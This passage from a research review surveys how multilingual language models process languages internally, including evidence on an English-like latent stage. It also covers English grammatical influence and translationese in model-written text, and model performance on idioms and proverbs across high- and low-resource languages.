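| Mean difference | The failing run's own state, plus the average difference between successful and failing runs |

Only the matched donor is specific to the sentence being translated. If all four donors have the same effect, that effect can't depend on the content.

The experiment used 22 pairs of translation directions. In seven pairs, both directions had the same target language, so any improvement in those pairs had to come from content. The other 15 pairs had different target languages, and in six of those the donor came from a translation into English. Nine additional pairs used reading-comprehension questions that the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another.

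In the six pairs with English donors, Qian and Scherrer measured how closely the output matched an English reference translation, using chrF++, which scores shared characters and words from 0 to 100. Before layer 15 of Gemma's 34, patching raised the score by less than 2 points. The matched donor raised it by 8.0 points at layer 15 and 28.5 at layer 16, and the shuffled donor raised it by 7.8 and 28.5. The two averaged donors raised it by about as much. Between 68% and 94% of the outputs were in English, so a signal unrelated to the sentence was enough to switch the output language.

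Content first made a difference at layer 17. In the pairs with the same target language, the matched donor improved translations by 1.79 points at that layer, while a donor from the wrong sentence worsened them by 2.35. The effect was clearer on the reading questions, where accuracy with the matched donor rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With the shuffled donor, it levelled off at 26%, close to chance for four-option questions.

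Donors from translations into languages other than English took effect less often than English donors, and mostly only at layers 22 to 24. A Chinese donor changed the language of at most 44% of the outputs that should have been in Khmer. The method hardly worked between closely related languages. A Swedish donor changed at most 12% of outputs that should have been in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, and a Russian donor changed at most 8% of those that should have been in Ukrainian.

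Two larger models showed the same order at different depths:

| Model | Number of layers | Switch to English | Content | Final target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Qwen closely resembled Gemma. The stages overlapped more in Llama, where the switch built up gradually over layers 10 to 13 and the matched donor was already slightly better than the shuffled one at layer 13. The last column is less certain than the others because it comes from the Swedish and Russian donors, which rarely changed the language.

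### Is English really the default?

The main experiment shows that a signal for English can take effect in the middle layers before the content does. It doesn't show that English is a default, meaning that a model asked for Chinese starts out set to English, because the donors that switched the output to English came from prompts that had asked for English.

The late effect of the other donors is better evidence. If the middle layers held the requested language, a Chinese donor should have switched the output to Chinese as early as an English donor switched it to English. However, Qian and Scherrer changed the state of only one token. The prompt still named the original target language, and later layers could have used that to undo the change.

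They also used the logit lens on unaltered runs. When Gemma translated from English into Nynorsk, the probability of common English grammatical words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. English appeared even though the prompt asked for another language, but it may have come from the sentence to be translated, which was in English. The English words were also still rare at layer 16, where the English donors took effect, and became common only after content had begun to matter at layer 17.

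The early switch isn't confined to English. In places, Qian and Scherrer describe the default as favoring English and other high-resource languages in the Latin alphabet. Dumas and colleagues switched Llama-2 to Italian before the concept was in place. When Gemma was supposed to write Kashmiri, which it does very badly, even Russian and Ukrainian donors changed the language at layer 17. A default toward the languages the model writes most easily therefore fits the evidence at least as well as a default toward English alone.

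In either case, the experiment mainly concerns how a model chooses its output language. Adding the same vector to every sentence was enough to produce English, which suggests something more like a language setting than an English draft that the model later translates. A fault in that setting could cause output in the wrong language, but it would not explain English patterns in a sentence that is in the right language.

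### Different methods find different languages

Wendler and colleagues measured how much of each hidden state in Llama-2 pointed in directions that affect the token scores. On their scale, this was about 20% through most of the largest model and rose to about 30% in the last ten layers. The logit lens therefore could not show most of what the middle layers contained. The researchers did not conclude that Llama-2 translates everything into English and back.

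They proposed that these layers represent concepts rather than words, and that the concepts lie closer to English tokens than to others. A hidden state for sweetness might then show up as *sweet* because that is the nearest token, even though the state represents the concept rather than the English word. On this account the model doesn't compute in English, although its concepts may still be biased toward English.

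The choice of method also affects the result. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, examined up to 12 models and 27 languages, applying three methods to the same hidden states:

- The ordinary logit lens, which found the most English.
- The tuned lens, which adjusts each hidden state before reading it, to allow for the differences between middle and final layers. It found less English and more of the languages used in the task.
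- A Gaussian mixture model, which learns where the hidden states for text in each language tend to lie and then judges which language a new state most resembles. It also found less English, and found signs of mixing between languages in earlier layers.

In Llama-3.1, the ordinary lens still gave English a large share in layers where the mixture model already favoured the task's languages. In the two models that Bayazit and colleagues followed through pretraining, the mixture model and the lens methods rarely identified the same main language at any stage.

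All three methods have weaknesses. The ordinary lens depends on the model's output vocabulary, where English words remain easy to reach. The tuned lens learns to predict the final state, so it may hide a real English stage, which is why Wendler and colleagues did not use it. The mixture model learns from text in each language and may partly be detecting the language of the prompt. Nobody can observe the latent language directly, so nobody can check which method is right.

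Some comparisons between models are still valid. When Bayazit and colleagues used the ordinary lens on translations between non-English languages, English competed strongly in Llama-2, less in Aya-23, and least in the more multilingual Apertus. This agrees with the earlier finding that the latent language follows the training data. Instruction tuning made little difference, even though its data is usually less multilingual than pretraining data.

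### A shared space without English

If hidden states aren't really English, they may belong to a space that all the languages share. Dumas and colleagues tested this by averaging a concept's hidden states across prompts with words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, but not English. They then had the model translate the average into Chinese. The model translated it better than a state from a single prompt, whereas averaging should have made the translation worse if each state had been tied to its own language. Several other models, including Aya-23, gave the same result.

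The experiment used simple concepts such as books and lemons, for which most languages have a close equivalent. It did not test words such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods. A shared space could also be biased toward English, and Dumas and colleagues suggest that Western cultural biases may spread through it. If a model learned about weddings mostly from American text, its Yoruba and Korean outputs might both describe American weddings.

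Testing whether English creates this shared space requires varying the training data. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20% to 90% of the text, except in one model trained on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English. They then trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model, a second network that breaks the model's calculations into features, each active for particular kinds of input. The transcoder lets researchers trace how features in one layer affect those in later layers.

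The study measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread across the languages. In the 12-layer models, features were fairly language-specific in the early layers, more widely shared in the middle, and more specific again near the output. The model with no English had the same pattern, with the most sharing in layers 5 and 6. A shared space could therefore form without English or any other dominant language.

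As English's share of the training text grew, the overlap between its features and those of the other languages rose from 77% to 84%. So multilingual training seems to produce the shared space, while the mix of languages helps determine how English-like it is. These models had at most about 178 million parameters, and the pattern did not appear in models with only four layers. The researchers did find it in Llama-3.2-1B, and Anthropic reported in 2025 that some features of its much larger model Claude are shared across English, French and Chinese.

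Harrasse and colleagues attributed part of their models' weaker performance in other languages to failures of skill. The last layers had weak language-specific features, and Arabic words were cut into so many tokens that the early layers had to reassemble them. Models may also use the shared space less for smaller languages. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that in R1-Qwen-32B, hidden states for high-resource languages resembled those for English more than those for other languages did. If "working in English" were simply a handicap, high-resource languages ought to suffer from it most.

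### From hidden states to finished text

An English-like hidden state doesn't necessarily lead to an English-like answer, because later layers can change it. Zhong and colleagues asked Llama-2, in Japanese, which month the new school term starts in Japan. Its middle layers favoured September, when American schools usually start, but the later layers changed this to April, which is correct. LLM-jp's middle layers did not favour September. This is a single example, and the question named Japan. If a user doesn't name a country, the later layers have less information for correcting the American answer, so it might remain.

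Models can also learn English patterns from translated training text and reproduce them without an intermediate English stage, so English-like output does not prove that a model works internally in English.

Schut and colleagues found that content words passed through English much more often than grammatical words did. If this step affects the output, it should influence word choice and meaning more than articles or prepositions. English-like grammar would then more likely come from the training text or the last layers.

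Schut and colleagues link English-centred processing to poorer fluency in other languages, but they did not test the link. Wendler and colleagues left the effect on outputs to future work, and Bayazit and colleagues left open whether disagreements between their methods predict failures in the text. A proper test would check, within one model, whether the sentences with the most English in their hidden states also have the most English-like wording. Researchers could then reduce the English component of the hidden states and check whether the wording moved closer to native text without the model becoming worse at the language.

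## English patterns in the vocabulary and grammar of other languages

Researchers can look for English patterns in a model's sentences without knowing which language the model works in. *Multilingual BERT has an accent* (Papadimitriou, Lopez and Jurafsky, 2023) was one of the first studies to measure these patterns. It examined multilingual BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts missing words and learned from text in 104 languages, with more English than any other. *Is Multilingual BERT Fluent in Language Generation?* (Rönnqvist, Kanerva and colleagues, 2019) had already found the model worse than single-language models and especially weak at writing Nordic languages. The 2023 study tested whether, besides this lack of skill, the model's grammar leaned toward English.

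### Spanish pronouns and Greek word order

Papadimitriou and colleagues picked two points of grammar where speakers have a choice and English has almost none:

- Spanish speakers can include a subject pronoun (*yo volveré*, "I will return") or leave it out (*volveré*). English needs the pronoun.
- Greek speakers can put the subject before or after the verb, depending on what they want to emphasise. English nearly always puts it first.

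A model trained only on Spanish should have learned when speakers include the pronoun, without any influence from English. The researchers therefore compared multilingual BERT with BETO, a Spanish-only model, and GreekBERT, a Greek-only one. They took 2,939 real Spanish sentences and 1,871 Greek ones, and calculated a ratio for each model:

r = average score of the English-like sentences / average score of the other sentences

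The score measures how strongly the model predicts one key word, which in Spanish is the main verb. The two groups contain unrelated sentences, so r means little on its own. But if r were 0.9 for BETO and 1.1 for multilingual BERT, the multilingual model would be scoring sentences with pronouns relatively higher than BETO does. In the experiment, r was significantly higher for multilingual BERT in both languages.

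This result is consistent with English influence, but it could have other causes. French and German also require subject pronouns, and multilingual BERT was trained on both. The single-language models were also trained on different text. All the models were given each sentence on its own, although both choices depend heavily on context.

The study measured preferences, and models may behave differently when writing whole texts. *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?* (2026) tested newer models on Chinese, another language whose speakers often drop pronouns. It tested only whether models understand sentences with missing pronouns, and left to future work whether they drop pronouns as native speakers do.

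### Native sentences and English copies

The benchmark by Nakai and colleagues extends this kind of test to 39 newer models and 5,583 sentence pairs. Each pair contains a native sentence and a literal copy of another language's construction, and a model fails if it gives the copy the higher score. The copies in the English column below are English sentences built on foreign patterns, such as "I play of the cello", while those in the other columns follow English patterns.

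| Model | English | French | German | Chinese | Swedish | Japanese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, smallest | 5.7% | 23.3% | 37.8% | 31.1% | 50.7% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 4, largest | 5.1% | 18.7% | 37.8% | 36.5% | 43.0% | 45.9% | 57.4% |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 7.5% | 16.1% | 34.0% | 45.0% | 42.3% | 49.9% | 61.0% |
| Swallow (extra Japanese training) | 6.2% | 28.9% | 66.2% | 54.4% | 50.7% | 37.8% | 72.6% |

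In Portuguese, all four models fail more often than the roughly 50% expected from random choice, so they favour the English construction. Many of the hardest pairs involve possessives. Portuguese speakers normally say *eu lavei o rosto* ("I washed the face"), but all 28 English-centred models in the study preferred *eu lavei meu rosto* ("I washed my face"). In Chinese, 27 of the 28 preferred "I brushed my teeth" to the more natural version without "my".

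Model size made little difference across the study, and the smallest and largest Gemma models had almost the same failure rates in German and Japanese. Larger models are usually more skilled, so this suggests that the problem is not simply a lack of skill. The training mix seems to matter more. Swallow, which had extra Japanese training, had the lowest Japanese failure rate of the 39 models but still failed on more than a third of the pairs.

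These rates overstate how often the problem would occur in ordinary writing, because the researchers looked for constructions that a model had already found difficult. The rates also don't rank the languages fairly. Annotators strongly preferred the native sentence in 75% of the French pairs but only 58% of the Portuguese ones, so the Portuguese pairs were harder. The method works less well for models with chat training. A chat-trained version of Gemma 4 failed on 52.8% of the English pairs, which reflects the scoring of isolated sentences more than the model's English.

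Similar preferences appear in Swedish. Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026), in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, paired unnatural machine translations of film subtitles with idiomatic versions by a native speaker. One translation of "poor little thing" was *stackars lilla sak*, although Swedish speakers use *sak* ("thing") only for objects. The smaller models tested often preferred the translated wording. They chose the idiomatic version more often when the prompt left out the English original, the condition closest to ordinary writing, but even then they often preferred the translation.

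### Measuring whole collections of text

A model's preference for one sentence over another doesn't show what it will write. Guo and colleagues had six models write short descriptions of 3,722 popular Wikipedia topics in English, French and Chinese, and compared these with Wikipedia's own descriptions in each language. The models came from the 2024 Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had 7 to 12 billion parameters, so they were much weaker than current ones.

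The first measure, lexical divergence, compares how often each word occurs in the model's texts and in the human ones. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far both sets of frequencies are from their average:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

P is the human distribution, Q is the model's, and M is the average of the two. KL(P‖M) is the sum of P × log₂(P/M) over all words.

Suppose a language has only two words. Humans use each of them half the time, while the model uses the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. The average is then 65% for the first word and 35% for the second.

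- From the human distribution to the average: 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.65) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.35) ≈ 0.068
- From the model's distribution to the average: 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.35) ≈ 0.078

The divergence is the mean of these two numbers, about 0.073 bits. Identical distributions score 0, and distributions with no words in common score 1.

The second measure, syntactic divergence, compares sentence structures. A program turns each sentence into a dependency tree, which links every word to the word it belongs to. In "she bought old books", *she* and *books* depend on *bought*, and *old* depends on *books*. The words themselves don't count, only their parts of speech and the links between them. Two sentences are similar if their trees contain many of the same small structures. The divergence is then:

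average similarity among human sentences + average similarity among model sentences − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

With similarities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6, this gives 0.6 + 0.7 − 1.2 = 0.1. The whole divergence here comes from the model's sentences being more alike than the human ones, so a repetitive model can get a high score without writing like an English speaker.

The table gives the results for two of the models as percentages. The "human" columns compare two separate samples of human text, which also differ somewhat.

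| Language | Vocabulary: human | Llama-3.1 | Qwen2 | Syntax: human | Llama-3.1 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 23.07 | 26.79 | 25.31 | 3.53 | 16.80 | 13.67 |
| French | 24.25 | 31.52 | 31.18 | 3.22 | 11.27 | 12.10 |
| Chinese | 25.91 | 33.29 | 37.08 | 2.93 | 10.32 | 20.66 |

The vocabulary of all six models was further from human text in French and Chinese than in English, as one would expect if models write best in English. In syntax, only three models, including Qwen2, were further from human text in Chinese than in English. The other three were closer in Chinese, including Llama-3.1, which scored 10.32 in Chinese and 16.80 in English.

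Guo and colleagues warn against comparing syntax scores across languages, because the program that builds the trees analyses some languages in more detail than others. They cite the lower human score in Chinese as a sign of this. The difference in human scores is too small to explain Llama's result, since Llama's score is 4.8 times the human score in English and 3.5 times in Chinese, but the program could still affect the scores in other ways. The scores are best for comparing models within one language, and they don't show that models handle Chinese syntax worse than English syntax.

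Some of the divergence has nothing to do with English. Qwen1.5, from a Chinese developer, was the furthest from human text on both measures in all three languages, including Chinese. Guo and colleagues suspect that the Qwen models learned from too much machine-written text. All the models' Chinese vocabulary also became more natural when the researchers raised the temperature, which makes a model choose less probable tokens more often.

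### Which patterns are English?

Both measures show how far a model's text is from human text, but not in which direction. Guo and colleagues therefore also plotted the sentence structures of Llama-3.1's Chinese alongside those of human Chinese and human English. The model's Chinese lay closer to the English. The plot reduces many dimensions to two, which can distort distances, so it is weak evidence by itself.

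They also counted sequences of parts of speech that are common in English and rare in Chinese. Each count is out of 40,000 sequences:

| Sequence | English example | Human English | Human Chinese | Llama-3.1's Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective, conjunction, adjective | *blue and white* | 37 | 4 | 22 |
| Pronoun, auxiliary, verb | *it was built* | 175 | 10 | 56 |
| Preposition, determiner, noun, preposition | *at the end of* | 300 | 3 | 22 |

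All three counts move from the Chinese figure toward the English one. But the study gives no counts for Llama's own English, and quirks of machine-written English could explain some of the shift. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, three models increased the number of adjectives in people's essays by 57–90% and the number of coordinating conjunctions, such as *and*, by 13–90%. A model with those tendencies might overuse "blue and white" in any language.

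The other two sequences are better evidence. The same three models cut pronouns by 40–60% and determiners, such as *the* and *this*, by 25–50%. If Llama-3.1 does the same, sequences containing them should be rarer in its Chinese. Instead, the two sequences were about six and seven times as common as in human Chinese, which suggests English influence. However, Guo and colleagues chose these sequences as illustrations, and a full count might include others that moved away from English.

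This kind of check will matter more with newer models. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) compared English texts by 14 models with paraphrases produced by translating those texts into Japanese and back. Nearly all the most advanced models overused rare word pairs and verbs made from nouns, while the older Llama models did so little or not at all. In one model family, the effects grew with each stage of training after the first. An unusual sentence in a new model's French may therefore reflect the later training rather than the influence of English.

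### German that looks translated

In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues used speeches from the European Parliament to test whether a model's text resembles translations from English. For German, Spanish and Greek, they trained a classifier to distinguish speeches by native speakers from human translations of English speeches. It used features such as sentence length, punctuation, sequences of parts of speech and the frequency of small grammatical words, but not topic. It correctly classified more than 99% of new human texts in each language.

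The researchers then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 the opening sentence of a speech and had them continue it in the same language. They also had both models translate English speeches. The table shows how many of the resulting texts the classifier judged to be translations:

| Text | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's translations | 100% | 99.6% |
| Llama's translations | 100% | 95.3% |
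| Gemini's own speeches | 60.2% | 56.6% |
| Llama's own speeches | 37.6% | 34.7% |

These figures count whole texts of about 2,000 tokens. Gemini's 60% for German means that 60% of its texts had more in common with translations than with native speeches, not that 60% of its sentences sound translated.

English served as a control. If machine writing always looked translated, a classifier for English should have flagged the models' English speeches as often. It flagged some, but considerably fewer. Valentini and colleagues repeated the test with a smaller collection whose speakers were more certain to be native. The English speeches then showed almost no sign of translation, while the models' German still scored 18–26% higher. However, the stricter German classifier recognised only 60.6% of Llama's actual translations, so it may also have missed some translation-like features in Llama's own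 speeches.

The Spanish result for Llama needs more caution. The classifier rated Llama's English text, translated into Spanish by Google Translate, as less translation-like than the text Llama wrote directly in Spanish. A classifier that measured only the effects of translation should not produce this result. Llama used the article *el* less than half as often as humans or Gemini did, and the classifier treats frequent use of *el* as a sign of translation. The score therefore partly reflects Llama's infrequent use of *el*.

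Parliamentary speech is also an unusual test because most of the German text in the parliament's multilingual records is translated, since members speak many languages. Models' training data probably includes some of this text, so a German parliamentary speech written by a model may resemble a translation. The same model's German emails or stories could look less translated.

### What readers notice

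Native speakers may not notice these English patterns. Valentini and colleagues showed annotators 60 single sentences in German and 60 in Spanish, some written by humans and others by models. The German annotator judged none of Gemini's sentences to be translations, although the classifier had flagged 60.2% of its texts. The share judged to be translations was 37.5% for Llama's German and 28.6% for each model's Spanish. These percentages are consistent with samples of only seven or eight sentences per model, and the annotators were co-authors of the paper.

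The two results are compatible because the annotators mostly reacted to odd words, which the models tend to avoid. *Äußerst* ("extremely") is a sign of translated German, and the models used it about as rarely as native speakers. The models use *auch* ("also") slightly too rarely, but no reader can tell that from one sentence. Valentini and colleagues think preference tuning removes only the faults people notice.

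Readers do better when they can compare two versions of the same passage. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translationese-index*, used this to build a measure that gives each text a degree of translationese instead of a yes or no. They fine-tuned one small model on very literal Chinese translations of English texts and another on idiomatic translations of the same texts. The index compares the probabilities that the two models give to a new translation:

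index = log P(literal model) − log P(idiomatic model)

If the two logarithms are −40 and −46, the index is 6, and the translation is on the literal side. Both models learned from texts on the same subjects by the same authors, so the effects of subject and author should largely cancel out. This addresses a weakness of ordinary classifiers, which can mistake a difference in topic for a difference in style.

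Liu and colleagues had translation students rate 150 ordinary machine translations, with more than ten raters for each. The index correlated moderately with the average rating (about 0.42). Five other annotators chose the more translation-like version from each of 150 pairs. All five agreed on only 39 pairs, and on those the best versions of the index matched their choice 84.6% of the time. Because agreement was so low, there may be no clear human standard for the subtler cases. The index also requires the English original, so researchers would have to adapt it before using it on text that a model writes freely.

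### Where the patterns come from

Valentini and colleagues leave open whether the cause is internal translation from English or translated training text, but their results make the simplest form of internal translation unlikely. If Gemini wrote its German speeches in English first and then translated them, the classifier should flag them about as often as it flags Gemini's translations. It flagged all of the translations but only 60.2% of the speeches.

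The classifier's features support the same conclusion. Many of them are grammatical words, the kind of word that some of the models Schut and colleagues studied seldom processed through English.

The training-data explanation has more direct support. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) tested models on 46 expressions that standard Ukrainian rejects as borrowings or literal copies from another language. The models handled most of them well but failed badly on seven. Their performance depended little on how obviously foreign an expression was. They did worst where the non-standard form was common in written Ukrainian, and in these cases they are reproducing what Ukrainians write. Extra training on Ukrainian text helped with forms that were merely colloquial, but not with those that had become normal in writing.

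Speakers also borrow from dominant languages, which is a problem for the direction-of-error test. *QFrCoLA* (2025) tested how well models judge whether sentences are acceptable in Quebec French, and they did worst on English-influenced sentences. The paper suggests that such sentences are common on the French-language web, and even in official educational texts. A model that accepts them may be reflecting Quebec usage more closely than the reference works do.

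Neither explanation accounts well for Greek and Pashto. Models have less text to learn from in these languages, so one might expect more English influence, but the classifiers flagged fewer of the models' texts than in German or Spanish. Valentini and colleagues suggest three possible reasons:

- Translations between English and German or Spanish are plentiful, so models may have learned from more translated text in those languages.
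- Greek and Pashto have very flexible word order, so an English-like order may be less of a departure from normal usage.
- German and Spanish resemble English more, which may make English patterns harder for a model to suppress.

The first reason fits poorly with evidence that machine translation makes up a larger share of web text in smaller languages. The third conflicts with Guo and colleagues' vocabulary results, in which most models did worse in Chinese than in French, although French is much closer to English. Guo and colleagues measured distance from human text rather than resemblance to translation, so both findings could be right.

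The Pashto figures are also less reliable than the others. That classifier was only 87.5% accurate, and its examples of native writing came from Wikipedia, where some articles may be translations. This doesn't explain the Greek result, because the Greek classifier was the most accurate, at 99.95%. It recognised 100% of Gemini's Greek translations and 92.2% of Llama's. For these two models, at least, having less text in a language did not make their writing look more translated.

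## Idioms and proverbs in smaller languages

An idiom is a fixed phrase whose meaning readers can't work out from its words. A proverb is a fixed saying that passes on advice or an observation, often through an image. Yoruba speakers, for example, ask *eja n bakan?* (word for word, "fish is it or crab?") to find out whether something turned out well or badly. The example comes from MIDI, a dataset of idioms in 18 languages and dialects that Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*. Another sentence in the dataset uses the same words literally, to ask what someone wants with a meal.

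A model can know every word in an idiom and still miss its meaning, so it has to learn the phrase as a whole. Its training data may contain few examples, because any one idiom is rare in text. *A Parallel Cross-Lingual Benchmark for Multimodal Idiomaticity Understanding* (2026) describes this rarity as a serious obstacle, especially in languages with little text.

English can't always fill the gap, because many idioms have no counterpart in other languages. One example from the same benchmark is *bear market*, which Turkish speakers describe literally as a falling market (*düşen piyasa*). *Proverbs Run in Pairs* (2025) found that language models translate proverbs best between high-resource languages and between languages from similar cultures, and this lack of counterparts may be one reason.

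Seeing an idiom more often does not guarantee that a model will understand it. *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (2024) tested 13 older models on English phrases that can be literal or idiomatic, and found no consistent link between a phrase's frequency and the models' accuracy. On more frequent phrases, the models tended to be better at recognising literal uses but worse at recognising idiomatic ones.

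"Knowing" an idiom can mean several things, and researchers test them separately:

- **Recall:** the model can complete an idiom or give its meaning without any context.
- **Understanding in context:** it can tell what the words mean in a particular sentence, including whether the writer meant them literally.
- **Production on request:** given a meaning, it can supply an idiom that speakers really use.
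- **Unprompted use:** it chooses suitable idioms when it writes freely.

Most of the evidence concerns recall and understanding. Unprompted use matters most for majority-language bias, and researchers know least about it.

### An early test with proverbs

In *Are Multilingual LLMs Culturally-Diverse Reasoners?* (2023), Liu, Koto and colleagues compared how well models recall proverbs with how well they understand them. Their dataset, MAPS, contains 2,313 proverbs in English, Chinese, German, Russian, Bengali and Indonesian. To test recall, they removed the last word of each proverb and asked models to supply it. To test understanding, they put the proverb in a short conversation and asked models to choose between two interpretations. In one Indonesian conversation, a person whose boss has punished them for a mistake says *nasi sudah menjadi bubur*, "the rice has become porridge". The correct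 interpretation is that nothing can change the boss's reaction now.

Models recalled proverbs far better in English and Chinese than in other languages, and larger models recalled more. Their understanding varied much less between languages. The best multilingual model, mT0-XXL, chose the right interpretation for about 85% of Indonesian proverbs, roughly the same as for English ones, but for only 63–70% of Bengali ones. Seeing a proverb in a conversation evidently helped models interpret it even when they could not complete it from memory.

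These scores may overstate how much the models understood. When the researchers asked what the speaker did *not* mean, most of the models that had scored well did badly, even though the two options had not changed.

The researchers also tried to measure a "culture gap". They translated the Chinese proverbs and conversations into English, corrected the translations by hand and replaced Chinese names with English ones. They then compared each model's accuracy on this material with its accuracy on the original Chinese or original English material, whichever was higher. The gap was 5.7 percentage points for mT0-XXL and 19.4 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2. Llama-2 scored higher on the original English material, so its gap compares two different sets of proverbs. Some of that gap could exist because the Chinese proverbs were harder, regardless of culture.

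### Recall in 18 languages

MIDI covers more languages and newer models. Native speakers collected 2,278 commonly used idioms and placed them in 8,378 contexts. Each idiom appears in a sentence and a short dialogue. Idioms that also make sense literally appear in a second sentence and dialogue with that meaning. The high-resource languages are Chinese, Japanese and Russian, and the medium-resource ones are Indonesian, Vietnamese and Emirati Arabic. The twelve low-resource languages and dialects include Yoruba, Persian, Tamil, Javanese and three other varieties of Arabic.

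Every question has four options: the idiom's figurative meaning, its literal meaning, and a wrong answer of each kind. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the recall test, models saw the idiom alone and had to pick its figurative meaning. In another test they also saw the idiom in use and an English explanation of it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Recall: high | Medium | Low | With explanation: high | Medium | Low |
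|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.8 | 97.7 | 92.5 | 98.9 | 99.7 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.8 | 94.4 | 84.0 | 98.2 | 98.5 | 95.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 96.4 | 86.9 | 67.3 | 97.5 | 98.9 | 91.2 |

All three models recall idioms from large languages well, but their recall is lower for low-resource languages. The drop is 6 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 29 for Gemma-3, a much smaller model that anyone can download. Newer models have since replaced all three and probably have better recall.

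The explanation makes the question far easier, because the model only has to match an English definition to one of the options. Gemma-3 then reaches 91.2%, which suggests that it can read most of these languages well enough but hasn't learned the idioms. In a separate run, two smaller models received the English explanation of Yoruba idioms in dialogues and chose correctly only 14% and 34% of the time, so they probably could not read the Yoruba.

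These failures reflect a lack of skill, but MIDI can't show whether a model's mistakes also lean toward English. The benchmark doesn't include English, and its wrong answer options don't represent what an English speaker might assume.

### When the words are meant literally

The main test asked what a phrase meant in its sentence or dialogue, without an explanation. Here the order of the groups changed. GPT-5.2 answered 90.0% of the questions about sentences correctly in the medium-resource languages, compared with 65.1% in the high-resource ones and 68.5% in the low-resource ones. Separating figurative from literal uses makes the results easier to understand:

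| Model | High: figurative | High: literal | Medium: figurative | Medium: literal | Low: figurative | Low: literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 40.2 | 99.2 | 72.1 | 94.8 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.0 | 35.2 | 97.2 | 76.8 | 86.7 | 58.9 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 96.9 | 43.8 | 96.2 | 71.7 | 76.4 | 53.3 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 79.4 | 67.0 | 57.9 | 80.7 | 35.7 | 60.1 |

For figurative uses, the first three models did worst in the low-resource languages, as in the recall test. This pattern did not hold for literal uses, because these models often chose the idiomatic meaning when the context called for the literal one.

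Almheiri and colleagues suggest that the medium-resource languages score highest partly because fewer of their idioms have literal readings, but this explains only a small part of the difference. None of the Vietnamese idioms and only 57 of the 108 Indonesian ones have literal readings, so about two thirds of the medium-resource contexts are figurative, compared with half of the high-resource ones. If half of the medium-resource contexts were figurative, GPT-5.2's overall score there would fall from about 90% to 87%, still far above its 66% in the high-resource languages. Most of the gap comes from literal uses, where GPT-5.2 was right 76.8% of the time in the medium-resource languages and 35.2% in the high-resource ones. Almheiri and colleagues also suggest that developers filter text in medium-resource languages more carefully, but this remains untested.

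Models misinterpret literal uses of idioms partly because they tend to choose the figurative meaning. When shown each phrase without context and given only its two correct meanings, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the figurative one 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 77%. Mixtral picked it 49% of the time, and it also did best on literal uses in context. Writers mostly use these phrases as idioms, so a model that has learned an idiom well may choose the figurative meaning even when the context points to the literal one.

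Some questions were also flawed. The team wrote the answer options to fit the dialogues, but the literal option did not always fit the sentence, especially in Japanese. Native speakers of nine of the languages still answered 94% of a sample correctly. On the Russian questions about literal uses, they got 98% right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 30% right on the same questions. Flawed questions can't explain a gap that large, although the sample covered only a tenth of the idioms.

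Strong models tend to read idioms they know figuratively, even when the words are meant literally. But in the low-resource languages, Mixtral seems to fall back on the literal meanings of the words because it doesn't know the idioms. Its results there were 35.7% for figurative uses and 60.1% for literal ones.

Scores also vary widely among languages in the same resource group. MIDI classes both Kannada, a language of southern India, and Yoruba as low-resource. Over all contexts, GPT-5.2 scored 88.7% in Kannada and 52.2% in Yoruba, while Gemma-3 scored 81.3% and 23.9%. Gemma-3's Yoruba score is roughly what guessing would give. On this test, the models serve Kannada speakers better than Chinese speakers.

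### Supplying an idiom on request

Choosing a meaning from a list is easier than producing the idiom. Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *FFE-Hallu*, gave six models the meanings of 200 Persian idioms and proverbs, written in Persian, and asked for an expression to match. Two native speakers judged the answers:

| Model | Right idiom | Real idiom, wrong meaning | Literal or invented phrase |
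|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.5% | 19.0% | 20.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.5% | 24.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 22.5% | 38.0% | 39.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.5% | 40.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.0% | 23.5% | 69.5% |

Gemma-3 answered 67.9% of MIDI's Persian questions correctly, but in the other study it supplied the right Persian expression only 22.5% of the time. The idioms differ, and guessing helps only with multiple choice, but the comparison suggests that a good score for understanding idioms is weak evidence that a model can produce them.

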